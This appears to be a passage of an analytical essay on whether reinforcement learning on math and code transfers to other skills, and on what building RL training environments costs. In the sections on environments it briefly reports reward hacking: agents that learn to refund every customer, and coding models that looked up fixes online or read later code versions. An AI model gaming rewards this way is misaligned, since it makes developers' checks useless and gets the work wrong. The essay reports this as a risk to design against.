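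In a controlled test, Hu and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and ran RL on it separately with 40,000 problems from each of the three areas. No run produced a statistically significant gain outside its own area. The mathematics run gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 65.2% to 68.9%. The losses were in parts of the knowledge group, where the financial benchmark fell from 52.0% to 44.7% and one medical benchmark from 26.1% to 23.3%. The legal benchmark hardly changed, and another medical benchmark rose by two points.

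In the third run, the model was trained on knowledge questions. Its training reward rose by 71%, but it got worse on the knowledge benchmarks. Its financial score fell to 41.4%, lower than after training on mathematics. A relative gain would be meaningless here because the direct training that the team tried had no benefit. Hu and colleagues conclude that these subjects have too little in common for gains to transfer between them. If they are right, the result is weak evidence of a special barrier between mathematics and knowledge work, since training on one kind of knowledge question didn't improve performance on other kinds either.

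The team also tested the model at regular intervals during the mathematics run. After 100 steps, it had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5. More training on mathematics widened the gap between mathematics and other skills, at least in a small model that went through the same problems twice.

### Why the two studies disagree

The starting model probably matters most. Qwen3-14B-Base had never learned to work through a problem at length or to give its answer in a standard form. RL on mathematics taught it both, and both help on nearly any test. The model in Hu and colleagues' main experiment had already learned both from DeepSeek-R1 before the RL began, so RL could add only what was specific to mathematics.

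This is what we would expect if transfer is mostly a one-time gain from good habits. A repeat run by Hu and colleagues fits that explanation: they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a conversational model without R1's style of reasoning, on the same mathematics data, and it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, a spillover ratio of 0.22. But the models also differ in size and family, and none of these runs trained one raw model long enough to show its transfer stopping.

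The tests also differed in how far they were from mathematics. Huan and colleagues' reasoning group contains science problems, programming and planning, which usually have a chain of steps leading to one answer. Hu and colleagues' knowledge group has legal and financial questions, where a model may have to interpret a long document or weigh conflicting evidence. They tried to measure this distance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 1,470 problems from their benchmarks, and another model, GPT-4o, labelled each step as planning, setting up, executing, considering cases, checking and so on. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of step type $i$ in two fields, the Jeffreys divergence between the fields is

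$$J(p,q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The distance was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge questions. Mathematics and programming are the closest pair, in line with the transfer results. But mathematics is also closer to knowledge questions than programming is, and training on mathematics didn't improve performance on them. The labels record only the kind of step, such as checking one's work, and not the knowledge needed to do it well, which differs between law and mathematics.

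Long reasoning helps more on some tests than on others. After Huan and colleagues' RL run, the model's GPQA score rose by 15 points and its HeadQA score by less than 3. Both are multiple-choice tests on science or medicine. GPQA's questions tend to require several steps of inference, whereas a model often can't answer a HeadQA question on pharmacology unless it remembers the fact. The instruction-following score rose by less than one point, probably because most of those prompts require little reasoning.

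### Fields the model saw in pretraining

Another explanation is that transfer depends more on how much the model already knows about the second field than on how similar the two fields are. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built a data set called Guru to compare six fields, all with checkable answers. They trained base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one field at a time. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other fields. They improved at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables mainly when trained on those tasks directly. The pattern was much the same at both sizes.

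Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered the first three fields heavily, so RL on almost anything could bring out what the model already knew. In their account, the other three were less familiar, so the model had to learn something new. This is a hypothesis, because they inferred the coverage and didn't vary it. Differences in difficulty could instead explain part of the pattern. Within mathematics and programming, the easier benchmarks gained more from training on other fields than the harder ones did, and fields such as logic contained some of the hardest tests overall.

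Two earlier models with 7 billion parameters, both trained on mathematics, scored 1% or less on Zebra puzzles, which involve using clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. Guru-7B, which had trained on such puzzles, scored 39%. Both the puzzles and competition mathematics require deduction, breaking a problem into cases and checking for contradictions. Either these skills transfer less well than people assume, or the mathematics-trained models couldn't present a solution in the form the puzzle required.

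The hypothesis that RL brings out abilities already learned in pretraining has mixed implications for forecasts. Pretraining data contains a great deal of writing, legal analysis and scientific argument, so RL on mathematics might bring out ability in those fields too. But further RL would yield less and less unless pretraining improved.

The difficulty of the training problems also matters. When Cheng and colleagues restricted the mathematics data to harder problems, the AIME score was 5.9 points higher than with unrestricted data, but the HumanEval score was 9.2 points lower. The difference was small on a harder programming test. Developers who choose problems to maximize competition scores may therefore be reducing the gains on easier tasks in other fields. Training on a mixture of all six fields did about as well in each field as training on that field alone, and sometimes better. In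 these runs, adding fields was a more reliable way to get broad improvement than training harder on one.

### Mathematics helps programming more than the reverse

Transfer is uneven even between mathematics and programming, the two closest fields. In Hu and colleagues' controlled runs, training on mathematics helped with programming more consistently than training on programming helped with mathematics. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also found large gains in programming from RL on mathematics alone, as an earlier version had.

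Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, found the asymmetry in a different skill. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters to read several candidate solutions to a problem and pick a correct one. Without this training, a model chose correctly on 34.7% of programming problems. Training on programming raised this to 36.8%, and training on mathematics raised it to 36.5%, a relative gain of about 0.8. On three mathematics competitions, training on mathematics raised the average from 37.9% to 51.8%, while training on programming raised it to only 42.6%, a relative gain of about 0.3. The first ratio is imprecise because even training on programming raised the programming score by only about two points.

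Hu and colleagues think mathematics transfers better because it is a more fundamental kind of structured reasoning that programming builds on. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the programming runs were weak because software tests are a noisier check than comparing a mathematical answer with a reference. A faulty program can pass a short set of tests, and a correct one can fail because of a formatting problem. If noise is the cause, better tests would reduce the asymmetry. Hu and colleagues' survey of existing models also showed the reverse pattern, with programming-trained models gaining 15.4 points on mathematics and mathematics-trained models gaining 4.8 on programming. But those models had different starting points and training methods, so the controlled runs are better evidence.

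Mathematics was again the best source of transfer in a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) tested every pairing of mathematics, programming, general reasoning and database queries. Training on mathematics helped in all three other fields, but training on those fields did little for mathematics or made it worse. The largest gain was 25.9 points in general reasoning after training on mathematics. The figures are statistical lower bounds for compressed versions of the trained models, so the uncompressed models may have done better.

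The result is more encouraging than Hu and colleagues' earlier one, although the two teams share two members. However, the general reasoning and mathematics problems used the same answer format and checking program. A model that learned from mathematics problems to put its answer where the program reads it would have scored higher on both.

### Which skills could carry over

The most likely candidates for transfer are the habits Toner and Leech pointed to, such as splitting a problem into parts and backtracking, along with considering cases and checking the result. Huan and colleagues' analysis gives this some support. On mathematics problems, RL most often changed the ranks of logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation also changed the ranks of many words unrelated to the task. These connectives are also used in reasoning outside mathematics, as when a writer uses "but"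 to introduce an objection in a legal argument.

The experiments don't isolate these skills, though, because they measure only final scores, which also depend on answer format, length and knowledge. To show that checking transfers, for example, researchers would have to count how often a model catches its own mistakes on legal questions before and after training on mathematics.

RL on math and code is much less likely to improve a model's knowledge of other fields. A math problem contains no information about drug interactions or contract law, and the reward can't supply any. The small gain on HeadQA and the loss on one of the medical benchmarks Hu and colleagues used are consistent with this. RL may still help a model use facts it learned in pretraining, as on GPQA.

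Reinforcement learning on math and code probably teaches a model little about a field's conventions of quality, such as what makes a literature review fair or a short story worth finishing. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a clumsy explanation gets the same reward as an elegant one. Writing well requires knowing when to stop, what to leave out and what the reader already understands. Training on math might improve how a model plans an essay without changing these skills. It could also make the prose worse if the model brings habits such as exhaustive checking into the text.

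### Small models and tests with answer keys

Nearly all the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains don't transfer better in bigger models, but they could compare sizes in only four model families. Those comparisons showed no consistent pattern, and in one family the larger version started from a different model. Larger models acquire more knowledge in pretraining, so if Cheng and colleagues' hypothesis is right, RL should bring out more in them.

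The training runs were also short. Huan and colleagues' 140 steps used about 1.1 million graded answers, compared with more than five million in DeepSeek's 10,400-step run. The models rarely had to act over many turns, as an agent does. The closest case is Zhu and colleagues' database task, in which a model could take up to five turns to run queries and read the results. An agent that works for hours has many more chances to make mistakes and to recover from them, so transfer to that kind of work could be stronger or weaker.

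The main limitation of these experiments is that every benchmark has answers a program can score. This includes the legal and financial questions, which are hard only because they require knowledge and interpretation. The experiments therefore measure transfer between fields, not from tasks with a checkable answer to tasks without one. Moving from mathematics to essays changes both the subject and what counts as success. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates these two changes by varying the prompts and the type of reward independently.

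## Whether the prompts or the reward limit transfer to open-ended tasks

*Where and What to Reward?* is the revised version of a paper that Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) first released as *GRLO*. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, and trained copies of it that differed only in the prompts and the reward. Each copy trained on 5,000 prompts of one of three kinds, or on a mixture:

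- Math: problems with a single answer, from a collection of competition mathematics;
- Web: questions from many subjects, also with a single answer, such as how much work friction does when someone drags a 150-kilogram mass for ten metres;
- Chat: ordinary requests with no reference answer, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. Only 4.4% of them concern mathematics or statistics.

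The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model, and everything else stayed the same. All runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older RL method in which a second network estimates the expected reward, so the model needs to answer each prompt only once. Each run had 60 steps of 1,024 answers, or about 61,000 graded answers in total, and took less than three and a half hours on eight GPUs.

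### Changing the prompts, the reward or both

MATH500 and HumanEval test mathematics and programming. For open-ended work, the team used AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. A judge model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for length. Before training, the model scored 71.6% on MATH500 and only a few percent on AlpacaEval 2. The scores after training were:

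| Run | Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-RLVR | math | verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Math-RM | math | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web-RLVR | web | verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web-RM | web | reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat-RM | chat | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Web-RLVR+Chat-RM | web and chat | one for each kind | 77.6 | 81.1 | 43.6 |
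| Math+Chat-RM | math and chat | reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |

The first two score columns barely change from run to run, but the last one more than doubles between the first row and Chat-RM. A model trained on chat does about as well on mathematics as one trained on mathematics, while the model trained on mathematics does worse on chat.

The four runs on math and web prompts separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on math prompts adds 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and replacing math prompts with web prompts while keeping the verifier adds 5.2. Doing both adds 17.9, almost twice the sum of the separate effects. This makes sense because a reward model has little to score in a short answer to a narrow question, and a verifier checks only the final answer, however varied the questions are. Chat prompts have no reference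 answers, so no run pairs them with a verifier, and the experiment can't split Chat-RM's further gain of 13.4 points over Web-RM in the same way.

The differences are probably not just luck. The team trained Math+Chat-RM twice with different random seeds, and the runs scored 52.5 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2. They differed by four points on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. But two runs of one configuration are weak evidence for judging the smaller effects.

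Neither mixture did as well on AlpacaEval 2 as chat prompts alone, and neither clearly improved mathematics. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) found the same asymmetry with a different reward, which compares open-ended answers with reference responses. Training on mathematics alone averaged 22.6 on open-ended benchmarks, while training on a mixture averaged 30.7. Training on open-ended data alone raised the mathematics average to 49.8, and the mixture raised it further to 51.9. The case for keeping some mathematics in the data is therefore stronger than the table suggests.

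The order of training has a less consistent effect. In the first version of their paper, Yin and colleagues added a stage of math training with a verifier after chat training. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 45.8 to 51.1 for Qwen3-4B but fell from 35.7 to 29.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. After the extra stage, the 4B model answered two more of the 30 questions correctly on each of two AIME exams, but its MATH500 score fell slightly.

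### Why chat training raises mathematics scores

Chat-RM gained 7.6 points on MATH500, almost as many as Math-RLVR's 8.2, possibly because almost any RL improves Qwen models on this benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also reports large gains from incorrect rewards for Qwen3-8B, which is in the model family that Yin and colleagues used.

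Researchers disagree about why training with random rewards improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B's math scores. The model's earlier training data may have included the test, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards may also amplify something the model already does, such as reasoning in the style of program code.

But a random reward probably wouldn't have produced Chat-RM's result. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 with random rewards on narrow and broad sets of prompts. Random rewards could help on a narrow set of math problems that the model already tended to get right, because the most common answers were rewarded most often. On 10,000 varied prompts, random rewards made the model's output more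 random and weakened its skills. Chat prompts are also varied, so the reward model's scores probably tracked response quality to some extent.

Yin and colleagues also repeated four of the runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another family that had already learned to follow instructions:

| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
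| Math-RLVR | 46.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Web-RLVR | 42.6 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Math-RM | 47.8 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Chat-RM | 47.2 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

Arena-Hard is another set of open-ended prompts. The judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4. Chat training again matched mathematics training on MATH500, though neither helped much. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, Math-RLVR raised the score from 20.6 to 25.4 and Chat-RM raised it to 25.0. The transfer from chat to mathematics therefore isn't limited to Qwen.

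Training may transfer a general ability to produce a complete, orderly answer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA models, describes a similar effect in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that had already been trained by imitation to reason. Further training with a reward model, on prompts with no mathematics or code, raised their Arena-Hard scores by 18 to 20 points. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose by 9 to 11 points, and AIME 2024 scores rose by 1.5 to 2.6. The report attributes this mainly to less repetition and padding, which left more room for the solution within the length limit. But the responses that the reward model preferred didn't always follow instructions, and the same training lowered scores on IFEval, the test of exact instructions, by at least 12 points.

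In Yin and colleagues' runs, shorter answers can't be the main reason the model improved at mathematics, because the average length on MATH500 hardly changed. Learning the right answer format wasn't the main reason either. After chat training, the share of problems missed through format errors fell from 1.8% to 0.8%, while the share missed through faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0%. But the faulty reasoning category included answers that repeated themselves endlessly or only restated the problem, so some of that improvement may have come from the model making a proper attempt more often.

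Chat training also falls further behind math training on harder problems. Over three years of AIME exams, the raw model averaged 7.7%, Chat-RM 11.7% and Math-RLVR 14.3%. Chat training thus produced about 60% of the gain from math training, compared with 93% on MATH500. Neither kind of training increased the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts on the newest exam, AIME 2026. The raw model solved 36.7%, Math-RLVR 30.0% and Chat-RM 26.7%. Each exam has only 30 problems, so a difference of one or two problems means little.

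### More checkable questions, from more fields

If training only on mathematics limits transfer, developers could still use a verifier but collect checkable questions from other fields. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 230,000 questions from websites, covering subjects such as physics, finance and the humanities. Answers in these fields take many forms, and a rule-based program often rejects correct ones. For example, it would mark "4.9 N·m" wrong when the reference answer is "4.9 J", although the units are equivalent. In a sample of answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash marked correct, a rule-based checker accepted 22.2%. Ma and colleagues instead trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to compare answers, and it accepted 78.7%.

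Training on the wider range of questions also helped on other tests with answer keys. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on all subjects scored 39.5% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, compared with 35.6% when trained only on the mathematics questions. Its mathematics score also rose, from 48.6% to 53.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the SuperGPQA score rose by a similar amount, but the mathematics score fell slightly.

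Open-ended work benefited much less. Ma and colleagues also trained General-Reasoner-4B from Qwen3-4B-Base, the model that Yin and colleagues started from. In the first version of their paper, Yin and colleagues measured General-Reasoner-4B at 30.8% on AlpacaEval 2, close to what Math-RLVR later achieved with 5,000 problems. General-Reasoner had 46 times as many prompts and used roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, against about 26 for Chat-RM on a different type of GPU. It was still ahead on the AIME exams, at 16.1%, so the extra prompts and compute did improve the kind of work that the verifier could check.

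*R2-Write* (2026) suggests why training on mathematics might help so little with writing. When leading reasoning models write essays and stories, they mostly plan. They rarely check their work or backtrack, the habits that matter most in mathematics. This finding doesn't show that those habits are useless for writing, since human writers revise. A model trained on mathematics may have learned to revise but not do so when writing, because its training didn't teach it to recognize faults in an essay.

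### How much of the direct gain mathematics obtains

Math-RLVR obtained about 45% of Chat-RM's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and about 71% on Arena-Hard. These figures are the relative gain defined earlier, with chat training under the reward model as the direct method. They are not comparable to Leech's guess of less than 10%, which was for the spillover ratio. In raw points, Math-RLVR's spillover ratio is about 3 (its gain on AlpacaEval 2 divided by its gain on MATH500), but that does not mean mathematics problems teach conversation three times as well as they teach mathematics.

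A raw model gains a lot just by learning to answer at all. Qwen3-4B-Base initially had a 26.5% win rate on Arena-Hard, and 25.6% of its answers ran on until they hit the length limit. After mathematics training, only 3.2% did. A judge will rarely prefer an answer that runs on until it is cut off, so learning to stop probably accounts for a good part of the improvement in win rate. Formatting errors can similarly lower a raw model's programming scores. The raw Qwen3-8B scored 9.8% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, but 43.1% without any training once the team converted wrongly written line breaks and tabs.

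The course of training also fits this explanation. Math-RLVR scored 3.0% on AlpacaEval 2 after one pass through the mathematics problems, 27.2% after five, 29.7% after ten and 29.9% after fifteen. Chat-RM kept improving, scoring 7.9%, 42.4%, 45.1% and 61.2% at the same points. Mathematics training provided nearly all of its benefit by the fifth pass, as one would expect if it had taught the model how to answer questions in general. Alternatively, the model may have learned all it could from those 5,000 problems and would have improved further with new ones.

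Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had much less of this to learn, and its relative gain was much lower:

$$\tau_{\text{AlpacaEval}} = \frac{23.3 - 20.8}{35.1 - 20.8} \approx 0.17 \qquad \tau_{\text{Arena-Hard}} = \frac{27.2 - 26.0}{45.9 - 26.0} \approx 0.06$$

These figures are better guides to what more mathematics training would do for a current product, which already answers fluently. But they rest on changes of one or two points in a small model, so the true figures could be zero or several times higher. Other models in the first version of the paper fall in between or lower. The relative gain on AlpacaEval 2 was about 24% for Qwen3-8B-Base and 21% for Qwen2.5-3B-Base. A Llama model that had been trained only briefly on conversation gained nothing from mathematics, while chat training added 23 points. Those comparisons matched the mathematics and chat data less carefully than the later ones did.

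The asymmetry appears at 8 billion parameters as well as at 4 billion. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 81.4% on MATH500 and 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2 after chat training, compared with 80.4% and 23.6% after mathematics training.

### What the judges reward

A 4-billion-parameter model that beats GPT-4 Turbo in 61% of comparisons presumably wins more by matching the judge's preferences than by being a better assistant. Chat-RM was trained on one model's scores and evaluated by another model, and both may score the same confident, well-organised style highly. If so, the direct gain is inflated, and the relative gain understates how much mathematics training improves real quality. Learning to answer at all has the opposite effect, inflating the relative gain. The experiment doesn't show which distortion is larger.

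Yin and colleagues took precautions against bias from answer length, formatting and the choice of judge. On AlpacaEval, Chat-RM's answers averaged 729 tokens and Math-RLVR's about 440, but the adjusted score accounts for length. On Arena-Hard, a correction for length and formatting lowered the scores of the runs with open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points and left the order of the runs unchanged. The team also had a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, grade the answers with the same instructions. A second judge can reveal a preference peculiar to the first, but detecting a preference that language models share would require people to compare the answers.

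Even with a perfect judge of these answers, we would learn little about research judgment. Most chat prompts are requests for things like travel tips, explanations and drafts, which the model can produce in one response and a reader can assess within minutes. But a researcher choosing an experiment may not find out for months whether the choice was good. A reward model trained on people's immediate preferences would learn to favor proposals that sound sensible, whether or not they work.

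### Whether problems or trustworthy rewards are scarce

A shortage of checkable problems did not limit the models on the open-ended tasks in these experiments. The 230,000 questions in General-Reasoner improved chat less than 5,000 ordinary requests with a reward model. Chat prompts aren't scarce either. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models is open-ended, so users supply such prompts constantly. Early gains also require few prompts. In the first version of Yin and colleagues' paper, 1,000 prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 1.6% to 30.2%, and another 4,000 raised it to 45.8%.

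The reward is harder to supply, because human grading is expensive and reward hacking is a risk. Ma and colleagues add that a reward model usually has to be large to be effective. *Nemotron-Cascade* supports this, reporting that smaller reward models were more influenced by style and that a model with 72 billion parameters was better at handling responses unlike those it had trained on. Training became unstable or collapsed when the prompts were too different from the reward model's training data. Even with prompts similar to that data, the NVIDIA team left mathematics out of this stage because including it had lowered the AIME 2025 score by about two points.

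So far, developers have shown that a reward model works for short runs. Yin and colleagues trained for 60 steps and the NVIDIA team for about 800, while DeepSeek's run with a verifier lasted 10,400. Chat-RM gained 16 points on AlpacaEval 2 in its last five passes through the prompts and showed no loss on MATH500. It may still have been getting better at conversation, or it may have begun to exploit preferences that the reward model and the judge share. A forecaster who extends that curve to ten or a hundred times as much compute assumes that it was still getting better at conversation.

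A developer with ten times the compute can run a verifier on ten times as many mathematics problems, and the AIME results suggest that hard mathematics still benefits from direct training. On open-ended tasks, the same developer would soon reach the point where the model's score stops tracking quality. More compute would delay that point only if the developer could use it to build a better judge.

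## Building checkable tasks outside math and code

One response to weak transfer is to make more kinds of work checkable by a program, so that developers don't need a better judge. Programming had a head start because many of the checks already existed. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and used the tests that came with them to produce 21,336 training tasks. Office work has no comparable archive, because customer databases are private and companies don't write automatic tests for whether an employee handled a refund correctly. Developers have to build the software, the tasks and the checks themselves.

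### A customer return, step by step

*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that has to handle a customer's request to return an item according to the shop's written policy.

The builder first needs a simulated shop, with a database of customers, orders and payments, and tools the agent can use to do things like look up an order or issue a refund. Another language model plays the customer. Small details of the simulation can matter a lot. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a support desk for a fictional seller of computer parts, with over 2,500 records and 23 tools. One search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. When GPT-5.2 had to find all of a product's November orders, it got exactly ten, going back only to November 18, and reported them as the full list. If the tool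 had returned every order, a model would have no chance to learn from that mistake.

The next step is to write a task. Suppose a customer bought two keyboards at $40 each and wants to return one within the 30-day limit. The task writer adds this order to the database and works out the correct final state, which has one return, one $40 refund to the original card, and no other changes.

The scoring rule compares the final database with the expected one. A program can do this almost instantly, whatever route the agent took. *AgentMercury* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) adds rules that span several systems. In the keyboard example, such a rule might require every refund to have a matching entry in the accounts. The software doesn't create the entry automatically, so the agent has to find the rule in the company's documents and follow it. A database comparison can't show whether the agent gave the customer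 correct information, so checking that usually requires a model as judge.

The builder then calibrates the difficulty by having a model attempt the task, say, 16 times. Zhang would drop the task if all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, since a group of equal rewards contributes nothing to an update. *CRMWeaver* (2025), which applies RL to questions about customer databases, uses the same rule during training. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both a success and a failure is

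$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

In January 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews for Epoch AI with people who build or use RL environments. Several wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 28% in 16 attempts and 73% in 64. A task that nobody has solved may be impossible, so a second expert has to solve it without seeing the answer.

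Zhang measures the learning signal by the variance of the reward, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This is highest when the model succeeds half the time, and a task with a 70% pass rate gives about ten times as much signal as one with 2%. Yet one of the interviewees suggested discarding tasks at around 70%. The variance describes only the next update, and over a whole training run the model has more left to learn from a task it nearly always fails.

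Finally, the builder tests the task for reward hacking. If every customer in the training set is entitled to a refund, the agent can learn to refund everyone. Adding customers who missed the deadline fixes this, but for those customers the correct database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. The check therefore also has to cover what the agent told the customer. And if the program looks only for a $40 refund, it will miss an agent that also cancels the other keyboard. Models in coding environments have similarly searched for the solution online or read later versions of a program that already contained the fix.

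In his talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026), head of applied research at the training company Prime Intellect, recommends searching for such loopholes with adversarial prompts. He also recommends short training runs on a single environment, because some exploits appear only once RL begins.

### Starting from the answer

Most of Brown's talk is about tasks with no clear expected result. His examples include booking a flight, because there is often no single best flight, and handling a refund, when the agent is judged on whether it treated the customer well.

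His main technique is to start from a known answer and work backwards. A model can pick a passage from a collection of documents and write a question that the passage answers. Other models confirm that the documents contain the answer. The agent then gets only the question and has to find the passage itself. In a simulated website, the builder can plant the answer. For the flight, the builder could fill an imitation airline site with one flight that meets all the traveller's conditions and others that each violate one.

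This makes the task checkable by changing it. The agent learns to search thoroughly and apply stated conditions, which is useful, but it doesn't learn whether this traveller would pay $60 more to avoid a 5 a.m. departure. In real bookings, the agent also can't be sure that a suitable flight exists.

Brown therefore also wants to learn from the records of agents already at work. These records show what people ask for, and a model that sees the outcome of an attempt can often identify the mistake that made it fail. Developers can turn those mistakes into new tasks or into rubrics for a judge. Brown gave no figures for how much these techniques improve a model, and Prime Intellect sells tools for this kind of training.

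### What the labs are buying

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, large AI labs and smaller ones, who described mathematics and coding as the original markets. Coding is still in great demand, but one interviewee thought the mathematics market might be shrinking, and a founder said that math tasks don't transfer as well to other skills. The experiments described earlier only partly support the founder's view, since mathematics transferred better than programming in several of them.

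The interviewees expected much of the growth to come from enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports, building pivot tables and updating customer records. Many environments for these workflows imitate commercial software such as Slack or SAP. By autumn 2026, the data vendor Toloka was advertising a ready-made set of more than 2,500 tasks in 11 simulated industries, involving customer records, business planning software and support tickets. Buyers also want longer tasks in which an agent uses several applications.

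The reported prices vary widely:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Contract with a lab | often six to seven figures per quarter |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

The website price comes from Kourabi and Patel, who report that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to develop its ChatGPT Agent. At that price, they would cost several million dollars in total. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. Both sums are small compared with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026.

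Money is therefore probably not the biggest constraint. The interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks. They considered resistance to reward hacking the most important mark of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. Finding experts is fairly easy, but someone has to manage them and make sure they don't have a language model write the tasks. One researcher complained that many vendors use AI to produce imitation websites so full of bugs that they are useless for training.

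The interviews record anonymous impressions, and many of the interviewees sell environments, which gives them a commercial reason to predict growth. The complaints about quality are more credible because they reflect badly on the industry.

### What a task is worth

In August 2025, Mechanize, a startup that sells RL environments, argued that labs should spend far more on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the computing cost of one attempt. They expected a typical attempt to require about 500,000 tokens within a year, and used the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4's output. An attempt then costs $7.50. With 64 attempts per training run and five runs that reuse the same task, the total is

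$$0.5 \times \$15 \times 64 \times 5 = \$2{,}400$$

They take the 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but the R1 run described earlier made 16 attempts per question, which would lower the total to $600.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. His range for the number of attempts includes Mechanize's 320, so they disagree mainly about the cost of each one:

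| Estimate | Cost per attempt | Attempts per task | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize, attempts of 100,000 tokens (mid-2025) | $1.50 | 320 | $480 |
| Mechanize, attempts of 500,000 tokens (forecast) | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| Greenblatt, low | $0.10 | 100 | $10 |
| Greenblatt, high | $1.00 | 1,000 | $1,000 |

When a reader asked about the difference, Greenblatt replied that API prices can easily be three times what a lab pays for its own computing, which would bring $7.50 down to $2.50. He also expected labs to train on many smaller tasks. Another reader thought his estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100, because a run might have 100 steps with 100 attempts each. But those 10,000 attempts would normally be spread over many tasks. Mehta and colleagues, for example, made 16,000 attempts in total, with 16 at each of 1,000 tasks.

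The more it costs to train on a task, the more it makes sense to spend on building it. Suppose a builder can improve a $100 task by spending another $400 on it. If training on the task uses $2,400 of compute, the total rises from $2,500 to $2,900, so the improvement pays off if the model learns at least 16% more from the task. If training uses only $100 of compute, the total rises from $200 to $600, and the model would have to learn three times as much.

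Erdil and colleagues conclude that labs will soon spend a few thousand dollars per task and rely on full-time experts instead of automatic generation or low-paid contractors. Five months later, most prices in the interviews were lower than that, though well above $100. The argument also assumes that spending more money produces better tasks, which the interviews suggest is hard to achieve quickly. Greenblatt, who thinks that better environments are already part of the trend in AI progress, expected labs to spend roughly a tenth as much on environments as on the compute to train with them. He reasoned that labs have an industrial process for buying more compute, but not for buying more good environments.

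### How finely the work divides

The price of a task says little about the total bill without an estimate of how many tasks developers need. In January 2025, Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, told Barber (2025), in *Will Scaling Reasoning Models Like o3 and R1 Unlock Superhuman Reasoning?*, that the important question was how cheaply developers could set up verifiers for each new domain. If there are $F$ fields, each with simulated software costing $E$ and $m$ tasks at a price of $d$, the cost is

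$$\text{cost} = F \times (E + m \times d)$$

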